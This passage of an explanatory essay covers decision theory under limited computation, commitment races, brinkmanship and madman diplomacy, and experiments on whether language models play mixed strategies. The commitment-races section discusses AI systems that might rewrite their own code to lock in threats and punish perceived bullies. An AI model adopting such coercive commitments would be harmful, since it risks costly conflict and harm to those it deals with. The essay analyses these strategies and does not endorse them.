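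In the second model, Omega's search is the one that always ends, and the agent can trace it. If the second box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, the first result on its list, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best result it can prove is $1,000, again from taking both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. Omega finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

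The longer search hurts the agent because it lets the agent treat the prediction as settled. In the first model, the agent cannot follow Omega's endless search, and can reason about the prediction only through a theorem that links the prediction to the agent's choice. In the second model, the agent calculates the box's contents directly, and its choice then seems to make no difference to them.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because the agent in the second model also has weaker axioms. It cannot establish that Omega's proofs are trustworthy, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, reaches the same bad result in a model with more powerful imaginary machines. That model also gives one side stronger axioms and the other more power to carry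 out deductions.

### Choosing a policy early

The agent might avoid the trap by deciding how to act before it uses its full powers. Soares and Fallenstein introduce this idea with a blackmail case. A researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher can predict what the agent will do and will release the virus only if the agent is almost certain to pay.

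Once the virus is out, the agent loses less by paying than by refusing. An agent that decides at that point will pay, so the researcher releases the virus. The agent could instead compare policies, which are rules that assign an action to everything it might observe. If its policy is never to pay, the researcher doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing. Decision theorists call an agent that follows the best such policy "updateless" because it chooses the policy without first updating its beliefs on what it has observed.

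*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) uses a coin toss to show how the same problem arises from thinking. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. After heads, paying only loses $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

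Soto then replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, using even and odd in place of heads and tails. The agent can calculate this digit without being told it. If it does so before choosing a policy and finds that the digit means it must pay, it no longer has a reason to pay. An agent that expects to face this bet therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit.

Ignoring observations is not enough to help the program in Slepnev's game. Soares and Fallenstein assume the program follows an updateless theory, and it still writes 1. The program calculates the person's number rather than observing it, so to do better it would also have to choose its policy before doing that calculation.

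Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way to do this. The agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough results to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the better results as the policy dictates. A logical inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems, so this version of Drescher's problem removes the difference in axioms and leaves only the difference in computing time.

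Suppose the agent has a billion steps of computation, Omega has a million, and the agent chooses its policy after a thousand. At that point the agent cannot know what Omega will predict, but it may have learned that Omega tends to reward policies of taking one box, so it chooses such a policy. Omega has time to repeat those thousand steps, sees the choice and fills the box. The agent can later calculate that the box is full, but its policy is still to take only that box.

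The agent may still cheat a little, much as Bob's robot did in the trust game. If Omega fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only one box, the best policy is to take both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time, which adds slightly less than $50 to the agent's average payoff. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to Omega's confidence, the best policy is always to take one box.

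Demski calls his own proposal a dirty trick and admits that it gives no principle for deciding how early the agent should choose its policy. After ten steps, the agent's beliefs may be too poor to support a sensible policy, and after two million it may already know the prediction. Even a thousand steps would be too many against an Omega that had only five hundred. Choosing earlier handles more problems of this kind, but the agent then needs more computing power overall before its policies become any good.

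In a comment on the proposal, Soto argues that no general principle exists. Adding intermediate stages, with the agent choosing at each one how to use the next, leaves the same difficulty. The agent can still choose too early, before it knows enough, or too late, after it has learned facts it would be better off not using. To find the right moment, it would have to know in advance which facts those are.

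The weaker player must also be able to work out the stronger player's early choice. Omega can do this by repeating the agent's first thousand steps, but the person in Slepnev's game knows only that the program is a good predictor. If the program settled on writing 5 before it thought about the person, the person would still write 9 without knowing this, and both would get nothing.

### Refusing to reward exploitation

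The program could still predict the person's number but give in less often. Suppose it treats $5 each as fair. When it predicts a 9, it writes 1 slightly less than five times in nine and otherwise writes a number that makes the total too high. The person then averages a little under $5 from writing 9 and would do better to write 5. If the person writes 9 anyway, the program averages about 56 cents instead of the $1 it would get by always writing 1.

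The same rule works in the game of chicken from the background section. If two players toss a coin to decide who yields, each averages 2. If one commits to holding firm instead, the other can yield twelve times in thirteen and hold firm the other time. The committed player then averages (12 × 3 − 10)/13 = 2, no better than with the coin toss, and does worse if the other holds firm any more often. The player enforcing the rule averages 2/13, about 0.15, whereas always yielding would give 1.

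This policy works only if the other side knows about it in time, as with Schelling's threats. Slepnev's person has heard only that the program predicts well, so they will write 9, and nearly half the time both players will get nothing. A participant in the discussion of the smaller game asks why the program doesn't change itself into one that always writes 9. That change also works only if the person knows about it, since otherwise they will write 9 too.

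Even a person who knows about the policy may have committed to 9 earlier, or may think that 9 is fair. In either case, refusing costs both sides money without changing what the person does. The program could make exceptions for people who cannot respond to the policy, but then people would gain by making themselves unable to respond.

### Is the problem fair?

The stronger player may have made no mistake. Suppose a one-line program leaves the second box empty for everyone and displays a message claiming to have foreseen that the agent would take both. No agent can get a million from it, so leaving with $1,000 doesn't show bad reasoning. Drescher's Omega predicts much better than this program, but the weaker a predictor is, the less its forecast depends on the agent.

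A predictor with little computing power may respond both to what an agent decides and to how it reaches that decision. An agent that decides to take only one box might still find it empty if its calculation was too long for Omega to follow. This would be like losing a game that pays people for choosing options in alphabetical order. On this view, a theory of rational choice doesn't have to succeed in such problems.

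The trouble with this defence is that Omega fills the box for an agent whose decision it can follow. Demski's agent gets the million with just as much computing power as the agent that loses. Calling the problem unfair also gives the losing agent no way to do better. In ordinary dealings too, people act on general expectations about how someone will behave, even when they couldn't follow that person's reasoning in detail.

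Repeating the game removes much of the disagreement. Suppose Omega predicts that the agent will do whatever it did last time. Taking both boxes once gains the agent an extra $1,000 now but loses it $1 million in the next round, so it should do this only if it values the next round less than a thousandth as much as the present one. The agent needs no special theory to see this, because its choice causes the later prediction. But the disagreement returns if both sides know which round is last and Omega can reason about the agent well enough to anticipate a change in that round. It also returns if Omega examines only the agent's code and ignores its past choices.

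### When both sides try to commit first

Settling on a policy early may help a strong reasoner against a weaker player who can follow it. If both players do this, each wants to settle on a policy before learning the other's. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, studies players who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose.

Kokotajlo calls such players both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does. "First" here means before learning, or working out, what the other side has committed to, which doesn't have to be earlier in time.

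Suppose each player in chicken can either immediately commit to holding firm or think first. A player who thinks first and discovers that the other has committed will yield. If both think first, they toss a coin to decide who yields.

| | Think first | Commit at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Think first** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Commit at once** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Choosing when to commit is itself a game of chicken. If the other player commits at once with probability *c*, committing at once is worth 3 − 13*c* on average and thinking first is worth 2 − *c*, so committing at once is better when *c* is below 1/12. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each commits at once one time in twelve, and both do so in the same game less than 1 per cent of the time.

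But players who commit before thinking much may misjudge the chance that the other will also commit. If each puts it at only 5 per cent, each expects 2.35 from committing and 1.95 from thinking first, so both commit and each loses 10.

More thought might correct the mistake, but a player who is known to study the other side first and yield to any commitment gives the other side a reason to commit every time. The player who studies then gets 1. As in the card game from the background section, learning hurts the player because the other side knows about it. Kokotajlo is most concerned with cases in which many others can observe or predict a player's thoughts, so that secrecy and bluffing are impossible.

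Players can end up in conflict even if neither is aggressive. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who tries to bully them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One system counts any demand for more than its share under the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

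These standards can give quite different answers. Suppose two players divide 10 units of a good, and the second player has no use for more than 5 units. The Nash solution gives each player 5, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player two thirds of their maximum, which is 6.67 for the first player and 3.33 for the second. If the first player has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 11.67. Each sees the other as a bully, and they fight if both have committed to fighting bullies.

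One objection is that intelligent players would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they might commit before they are intelligent enough to do so. The situation resembles the centipede game because both players would gain from learning more first, but each wants to commit slightly earlier than the other.

Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system, unlike a person, could make a lasting commitment by changing its own code, and that it may also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These reasons don't show how often such fights would occur, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. The race also depends on what players expect of each other, because committing to an aggressive demand is a poor bet if many potential victims would fight back even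 at a loss.

### What updatelessness leaves open

Soto argues that being updateless wouldn't necessarily keep highly intelligent AI systems out of commitment races, though some researchers expect such systems to avoid them this way. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best given its prior, the beliefs it starts with. In the example above, two updateless players who start out 95 per cent sure that the other won't commit both choose to commit, so they collide even though each follows the theory correctly.

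Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this family of decision theories, objected in the discussion of Soto's article that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Information would harm it only if another agent punished it for knowing something, and that other agent should normally end up worse off for doing so.

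Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn freely, but says this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns. An agent that responds to the other player's commitment can avoid a collision, but the other player can exploit this, while an agent that ignores the commitment can't be exploited but may collide. The better choice depends on what the other player is like, which agents with different priors will judge differently.

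Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Soto compares beating a human at the board game Go with beating a copy of oneself. As a player improves, the human becomes easier to beat, but the copy does not, because it improves too. Smarter players can find better ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a larger share. Which ability would grow faster is an open question.

One commenter suggests a compromise in which an agent ignores some of its observations when it chooses a policy but always takes its own calculations into account. The agent would then never see thinking as a disadvantage, so it would have no reason to rush. It would lose money in cases like the bet on the digit of pi, but the commenter expects such cases to be rare.

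Soto doubts there is a sharp line between observing and calculating. More importantly, an agent that always responds to what it works out about others can be exploited by agents that don't. If every agent accepted the compromise, the race would stop, but each might gain by being the only one to reject it. The commenter would rather accept this loss than the confusion that comes from ignoring one's own calculations.

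### Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

A player could make a commitment that depends on the other player's. In chicken, suppose both commit to holding firm if and only if the other yields. They cannot collide, because neither rule allows a player to hold firm when the other does. The rules require exactly one player to yield but don't determine which, so the players still need a way to choose, such as a coin flip that both can see. They must also be able to check each other's rules, as the programs that read each other's code can.

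A mandatory delay is another form of conditional commitment. Each player announces a commitment that becomes binding only after a waiting period. When the period ends, each player confirms or withdraws their commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others choose. Two players who both announced they would hold firm can therefore notice the clash before they are bound.

However, the delay can start a new race, because each player wants the other to withdraw. A player who can prove that they will confirm no matter what happens wins this race. The procedure therefore also needs rules for the final decisions, and it works only if nobody can make a binding commitment outside it. It does not help players who committed before they heard of it.

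*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure from another simply by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a more modest claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution could still prevent disaster.

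Safe Pareto improvements are also meant to limit the damage from incompatible demands, without deciding who should get what. The players change how they will carry out their strategies so that, however the bargaining turns out, each does at least as well as without the change. For example, two players in chicken might agree that if both hold firm, they will stop short of a full collision and lose 2 each instead of 10.

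This works only if the milder penalty doesn't change how they bargain. In the original mixed equilibrium, each player holds firm two times in thirteen and averages 1. If they keep the same odds after the agreement, each averages about 1.19. But each has more reason to hold firm now that a collision loses only 2. In the new mixed equilibrium, each holds firm 40 per cent of the time, so they collide in 16 per cent of games instead of 2.4 per cent, and the average payoff falls back to 1.

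| | Chance that each holds firm | Chance of collision | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collision loses 10** | 15.4% | 2.4% | 1 |
| **Collision loses 2, same behaviour** | 15.4% | 2.4% | 1.19 |
| **Collision loses 2, new equilibrium** | 40% | 16% | 1 |

The players therefore have to commit to bargaining as if a collision still meant losing 10. They could do this by having representatives play for them, with instructions to play as before, provided each side can verify the other's instructions. Neither player gives up any bargaining power, so they can agree to this even if they disagree about what is fair. The arrangement also helps players who have already made incompatible demands, as long as their commitments allow a milder way to resolve the conflict.

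Some commitments might not leave that room. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study how AI systems or their developers could lose the option of using these arrangements, and how to preserve it. It also plans to test whether current AI systems bargain in ways compatible with them. The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and does not know how well the results will apply to future systems. It acknowledges that the work could backfire and says it still needs to think about how to reduce that risk.

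## Does unpredictability help states coerce each other?

Governments can't see exactly how other governments make decisions, and they can seldom make a commitment they can't later reverse. This is a particular problem for nuclear threats. If each side can destroy the other, carrying out the threat would also ruin the state that made it, so the target has good reason to suspect a bluff. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that such threats may be especially hard to make credible when a state makes them on behalf of an ally.

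Around 1960, two American strategists described how uncertainty could make a threat of disaster believable. Daniel Ellsberg considered leaders who seem irrational enough to choose disaster, while Thomas Schelling considered leaders who don't want disaster but create a danger they can't fully control.

### Seeming mad enough to do it

Daniel Ellsberg's lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, given in Boston in March 1959 and published in 1968, describes a victim who chooses whether to comply or resist, and a threatener who then chooses whether to accept a refusal or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes the threat implausible. Ellsberg says threateners can make it more plausible by binding themselves irrevocably, staking something they would forfeit by backing down, making the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or appearing irrational. He adds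 that some threateners, like Hitler, really are irrational.

A threat can work even if the target isn't certain that the threatener is mad. Suppose the target loses 20 by complying and 100 if it is attacked. If a sane leader would never attack and a mad one would always attack a target that refused, the target does better to comply once it puts the chance of madness above 20 per cent. Apparent irrationality helps the threatener here, whereas in some of Schelling's examples it protects the target.

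The idea got its name from Richard Nixon, who spoke in 1968 of a "Madman Theory" for ending the Vietnam War, according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted North Vietnam's leaders to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button.

### A small risk of a very large disaster

Schelling described a way to coerce an opponent without seeming mad, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) retells his analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge or dance about on loose gravel, and the other may give in before somebody slips.

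Threatening only a chance of punishment limits what a threatener loses if the threat fails, as an earlier example showed. It can also make the threat believable. Suppose a disputed prize is worth 1 to each side, and each would lose 100 in a war. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down loses 2 in reputation. If the leader threatens certain war and the target refuses, the leader would rather back down and lose 2 than fight and lose 100, so the target can safely refuse.

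Now suppose the leader threatens a naval blockade that carries a risk *r* of war. If the target refuses, it gets (1 − *r*) − 100*r* on average, which is negative when *r* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The leader loses 100*r* on average by going ahead with the blockade. When *r* is below 2 per cent, that is better than backing down.

| Risk of war | Target's average if it refuses and the leader goes ahead | Leader's average loss from going ahead | What happens |
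|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | The target believes the threat but refuses |
| 1.5% | −0.5 | 1.5 | The target gives in |
| 5% | −4.05 | 5 | The target refuses, expecting the leader to back down |
| 100% | −100 | 100 | The target refuses, expecting the leader to back down |

The range of useful risks depends on how much the leader would lose by backing down. If that loss were 1 instead of 2, hardly any risk would be both large enough to sway the target and small enough for the target to believe the leader would take it. Leaders can raise the loss by making threats in public, but *Out of the Loop Again* describes a disagreement about whether those threats should be vague. Scott Sagan argues that even a vague nuclear threat can trap a leader, who will face punishment at home for not acting on it. Other scholars think explicit threats commit a leader more firmly.

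Schelling points out that the disaster may also happen before the target has had time to comply. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but the car may crash first. If half of the 1.5 per cent risk in the blockade arises before the target can give in, the leader's average gain from a threat that works falls from 1 to about 0.24. With a total risk of 1.1 per cent, it would fall to about 0.44. The leader should therefore choose the smallest risk that still makes the target give in.

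The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. John F. Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba raised the possibility of shooting at sea. Meanwhile, a lost American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. Pauly and McDermott describe Nikita Khrushchev as the leader less willing to tolerate the risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) apply a numerical model of brinkmanship to the crisis, and their figures suggest it came very close to the brink.

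One objection is that none of these incidents could have launched a nuclear missile unless somebody decided to launch it. Robert Powell concluded that if leaders keep control and act rationally, nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that the chance comes from ordinary emotions. A frightened or humiliated leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control, or misread an unauthorised act as a deliberate attack. Each side knows this about the other, so a crisis can frighten both even though both leaders are sane and in command.

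This answer implies that the danger is harder to use as a tool. No leader can set the risk at 1.5 per cent if it depends on how other people will feel under stress. A leader who mistakenly believes the risk is 1.5 per cent will run it even when it is really 5 per cent.

### Why a believable threat may still fail

A target has no reason to give way if it expects the same punishment anyway. According to Pauly and McDermott, coercion works only if the target expects punishment for defiance and a reward for submission. A reputation for wild behaviour can make the punishment more believable but the reward less so.

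The target in the earlier example loses 20 by complying and 100 if attacked, so it should comply only if that lowers the chance of an attack by more than 20 percentage points.

| Leader | Chance of attack if the target refuses | Chance of attack if it complies | Target's average loss from refusing | Target's average loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 30% | 0% | 30 | 20 |
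| **Erratic** | 60% | 50% | 60 | 70 |

The erratic leader is twice as likely to attack a target that refuses, and yet only the restrained leader gets what they want.

The kind of madness people see therefore matters. A leader who seems fanatical about one goal may be fairly predictable, and a target can hope to end the danger by conceding that goal. The Nixon of Haldeman's story, obsessed with communism, was closer to this type. A leader who might attack for any reason or none can offer a target less in return for compliance. Shared risk has an advantage here, since a leader who creates a danger by sending ships can usually reduce it by calling them back.

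### Nixon's secret alert

In October 1969, Nixon tried to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring North Vietnam. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, reconstructs the operation from declassified records. American forces around the world raised their readiness in ways that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public would not. Even senior commanders did not know the purpose. Late in the month, eighteen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew over the polar ice towards the Soviet Union and back.

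The alert produced no visible concession on Vietnam, and American troops went on fighting there until 1973. Nixon had privately warned North Vietnam of grave consequences if there was no progress by 1 November, but he let the date pass without the major attack his staff had been planning.

The American archives are much better evidence of what Nixon intended than of what Soviet leaders concluded. The Soviet Union had fought China on their border that year, so its leaders could have connected the alert with that conflict instead of Vietnam. If they misunderstood the alert, the episode shows how hard it is to send such a signal, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had believed Nixon was mad. If they understood it and decided he was bluffing, the episode is more direct evidence against the theory.

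### Leaders whom the press called mad

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) compares many leaders rather than relying on one crisis. Roseanne McManus, a political scientist, measured each leader's reputation for madness by how news reports described them. Few leaders have such a reputation. In Good Authority, McManus reports that fewer than 8 per cent of leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 ever faced press accusations of insanity, even counting casual language, and that the press regularly called fewer than 2 per cent of them madmen.

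To test whether these reputations deter challenges, McManus used 62,384 observations, each covering one state's conduct towards another in one year. In 0.7 per cent of these, the first state started a military dispute, which need not have involved fighting. To test whether a reputation helps a leader who makes a challenge, McManus looked at whether the target responded with military action of its own in 759 disputes. Targets did so in 42 per cent of them, and each such response counts as a failure for the challenger.

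McManus later corrected a coding error that affected all the main results. The table applies the corrected estimates to cases that would otherwise have had the average chance of each outcome.

| | No reputation for madness | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance per year that a given state starts a dispute with the leader's country** | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6% |
| **Chance that the target responds with military action when the leader's country starts a dispute** | 42% | 35% | 59% |

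The first row is strong evidence against the idea that madness deters. The effect of a strong reputation remains when McManus leaves out American news sources, removes English-speaking Western countries, or keeps only pairs of states that had a dispute in the previous fifteen years. But Saddam Hussein is one of the two leaders in twelve of the twenty observations that influence the result most.

The result in the second row is less certain. The difference between 42 and 35 per cent could easily be due to chance, and only about fifteen disputes involved a challenger with a strong reputation. When McManus measures madness on a continuous scale and removes six extreme cases, the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero. In an earlier version of the study, which McManus (2017) summarised for the London School of Economics, the effect on retaliation was in the opposite direction.

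A slight reputation for madness helped challengers that held less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military capabilities. For a challenger with 20 per cent, the estimates imply that such a reputation lowered the chance of a military response from 42 to about 15 per cent. A strong reputation did more harm as the challenger's relative power grew. McManus explains this as a problem of assurance, because a powerful state can more easily come back with new demands. This explanation does not fit the deterrence results, where a reputation for madness did more harm to weaker countries, and McManus calls the overall support for it mixed.

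These comparisons can't fully separate madness from the conflicts that lead people to allege it. Journalists may call leaders mad because they are already heading for a confrontation. McManus uses reputations from the previous year and controls for recent disputes, which reduces but doesn't remove the problem.

### Gains abroad and losses at home

Experiments can separate the two by changing only how a leader appears. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments, which found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly hurts the leader at home. The bargaining result supports the theory more clearly than most earlier research did. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of calling a bluff, so the experiments are better evidence of how perceived madness changes people's judgements than of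 what a government would do in a crisis.

In *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* (Responsible Statecraft), Schwartz explains how disapproval at home can weaken a threat abroad. The public values competence and dislikes a leader who seems crazy, and foreign governments may then doubt that the leader has enough support to carry on. In the earlier example, a target that sees a 30 per cent chance of attack should comply. If it thinks the leader's public would prevent half the attacks, the chance falls to 15 per cent and it should refuse.

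Nixon seems to have understood this. In a private conversation in 1973, he said that the American system throws madmen out. Schwartz gives this as one of the main reasons Nixon hid his own attempt from the public. Donald Trump has been much more open. During trade talks with South Korea in 2017, he reportedly told his negotiator not to set a 30-day deadline but to say that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute".

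Trump's 2025 tariffs hurt American buyers as well as foreign sellers, so a reputation for recklessness might have made his tariff threats more believable. Vietnam, Israel and the European Union offered to lower trade barriers. But after a hostile reaction from voters and businesses, Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before reaching any deal. The United States later temporarily cut its tariffs on China from 145 to 30 per cent without any specific, substantive concession in return. Schwartz concludes that by backing down, Trump may have revealed he was less crazy than he wanted others to think.

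### The argument over Trump in 2026

James Boys of University College London gives a more favourable account in his book *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory*, which he summarises in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026). He credits the approach with replacing the North American trade agreement, revising trade deals with Japan and South Korea, and raising NATO allies' defence spending during Trump's first term. He adds that nobody can safely dismiss Trump's next threat, because Trump has carried out enough startling ones, including bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and imposing tariffs on allies.

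That record makes later threats more credible, but it isn't a list of successes. Schelling observes that a threat harms the side that made it when it fails, and that a successful threat is never carried out. Boys also says that when observers expected Trump to be bluffing, he was often pursuing policies he had favoured for decades. In those cases, someone who had read his past statements carefully would have predicted his actions better than someone who thought him mad.

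The concessions are hard to interpret too. Other governments may have given way because they need access to the American market, and would have done so for a calmer president. NATO members may have spent more because they feared Russia, or because they trusted American protection less, which is different from giving in to a demand. Suppose protection is worth 10 to an ally and the protector demands a payment of 3. Paying makes sense only if it raises the chance of protection by more than 30 percentage points. If an erratic protector might abandon even those who pay, allies may do better to spend the money on their own forces.

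Canada's experience in 2025 supports both sides of the argument. In June, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax within days, and the talks resumed. But on 1 August he raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. A government considering another concession therefore has reason to ask how long the relief will last.

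In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs against eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days, citing a framework for a future deal. Defenders can say that alarm got reluctant allies to negotiate, while critics can say that he retreated when they stood firm and financial markets fell. The events fit either account, and nobody can observe how the same governments would have responded to a more predictable president.

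The problem of assurance is most serious with Iran. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, after two months of negotiations. During the later war, Trump veered between threatening that "a whole civilization will die" and praising diplomacy, according to a NOTUS report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump's 'madman theory' backfires*. The ceasefire left the two sides 59 days to settle their disputes over Iran's nuclear programme and other issues. Even if Iran's leaders feared Trump, as his supporters argued they would, they would also need to believe that an agreement would protect them.

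Boys acknowledges this problem, and asks how an opponent who thinks a leader is mad could expect negotiations to work. He also warns that a threat, if believed, may lead the opponent to strike first. Samuel Seitz, a political scientist at MIT, is more sceptical. In the MIT Center for International Studies' *Do madman tactics work?*, he argues that problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance tend to make madman tactics ineffective.

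Frequent use may also weaken the tactic. In *Rebirth of the madman theory?* (The Conversation, republished by Fortune in January 2026), Andrew Latham argues that Nixon could seem dangerous because the American government normally looked controlled and cautious Soviet leaders feared miscalculation. Latham thinks threats can lose their meaning today because people share, mock and reinterpret them as soon as a leader makes them. Boys likewise expects Trump to become more predictable as his term nears its end, and others to become more likely to call his bluff. Opponents can decide to resist without knowing which threats are serious. If they have seen a leader carry out one threat in ten, they can estimate the odds, and in a game like Ellsberg's, a target won't give up 20 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 100.

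## What language models show about mixing, reading code and thinking longer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to experiment on than governments. A researcher can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change one payoff or one sentence of the instructions. Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and the researcher can switch this off in some of them.

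### Knowing the odds but not playing them

A language model draws each small piece of its text at random from a set of probabilities, which might suit it to mixed strategies. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with a version of matching pennies that economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had earlier given to people. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. The payoffs below are in dollars, with Row's first.

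| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

In other versions, Row's largest prize was $400 or $200. Row should still play Top half the time, because Row's odds have to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's prizes are the same in every version. Column should play Left less often as Row's largest prize grows, from 50 per cent of the time at $200 to 25 per cent at $400 and 12.5 per cent at $800.

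Foster tested three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The commercial models are not their companies' strongest. Foster started a new conversation for each decision, and the prompt described a single game against another participant without mentioning equilibrium or randomising. Multiplying or dividing all the prizes by ten made little difference.

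With the largest prize at $800, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies when they reasoned first. People had chosen Top 96 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows this can always play Right. Against a Row player who chooses Top 95 per cent of the time, the opponent then earns $195 on average instead of the equilibrium payoff of $150. Row gets $105 instead of $187.50 and hardly ever wins the $800.

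Some models looked as if they were mixing when they weren't. Playing Row in the version with a $200 prize, Gemma 4 chose Top almost exactly half the time, but only because Foster had listed Top first in half the prompts. It picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. The same problem may explain a more favourable result in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, where 25 models came close to equilibrium in matching pennies. That experiment shuffled the names and order of the options from trial to trial, which can make a fixed habit average out to an even split.

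Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning, and all 28 replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the right odds before settling on a single action. Several replies for Column calculated that Right should be played more often and concluded that Right was the answer. One Gemma 4 reply stated that in equilibrium it would toss a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

Gemini's replies resemble the level-*k* reasoning described in the background section. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize and played Right. The two beliefs can't both be correct, because Row does better with Bottom if Column always plays Right.

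To test whether models could carry out given odds, separately from choosing them, Foster removed the opponent and told the models to pick one letter with a stated probability, such as a third, and another letter otherwise. When the two letters had different probabilities, four of the six reasoning models picked the more likely one every time, and the other two did so in about 99 per cent of replies. Reasoning made Qwen3.8 worse at following the stated probabilities. Its choices missed them by 9 percentage points on average when it answered immediately and by 18 when it reasoned first.

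Letting the models see their earlier choices improved their averages without making them hard to predict. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters from one decision to the next at least 80 per cent of the time. In all 48 of its ten-choice runs, Gemma 4 used each letter five times, an even split that a fair coin would produce in about a quarter of runs.

### What a random-number tool repairs

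Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. When the instructions stated the probabilities, the models almost always used the tool, and the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. A perfect randomiser would also show errors of about 1–3 points in samples this small.

In the game, the models also had to decide that they needed to randomise. The first three columns of figures in the table describe Row's play when the largest prize is eight times the smallest. The last two show how much more than the equilibrium payoff an informed opponent gets, averaged over both roles and every prize.

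| Model | Plays Top without tool | Plays Top with tool available | Uses the tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 95% | 55% | 98% | 26% | −2% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 98% | 58% | 80% | 24% | 4% |
| **Nemotron 3.5** | 97% | 53% | 92% | 56% | 14% |
| **Qwen3.8** | 99% | 74% | 55% | 22% | 4% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 99% | 78% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
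| **Gemma 4** | 99.7% | 99% | 1% | 24% | 11% |

Foster estimated these gains by finding the opponent's best action against half of a model's replies to each prompt, then measuring how well that action did against the other half. When the models had the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna could have been due to chance, but the other four models remained exploitable.

Gemma 4 and Nemotron were exploitable for different reasons. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98 per cent of decisions when the largest prize was $200, but hardly ever when the prize was higher, apparently because it then rated one action as clearly better. Nemotron used the tool, but as Column it played Left 31 per cent of the time when it should have played it 12.5 per cent. The tool lets a model follow the odds it has chosen, but can't choose the odds for it. Foster suggests that people who know the right odds should give them to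 the model along with the tool.

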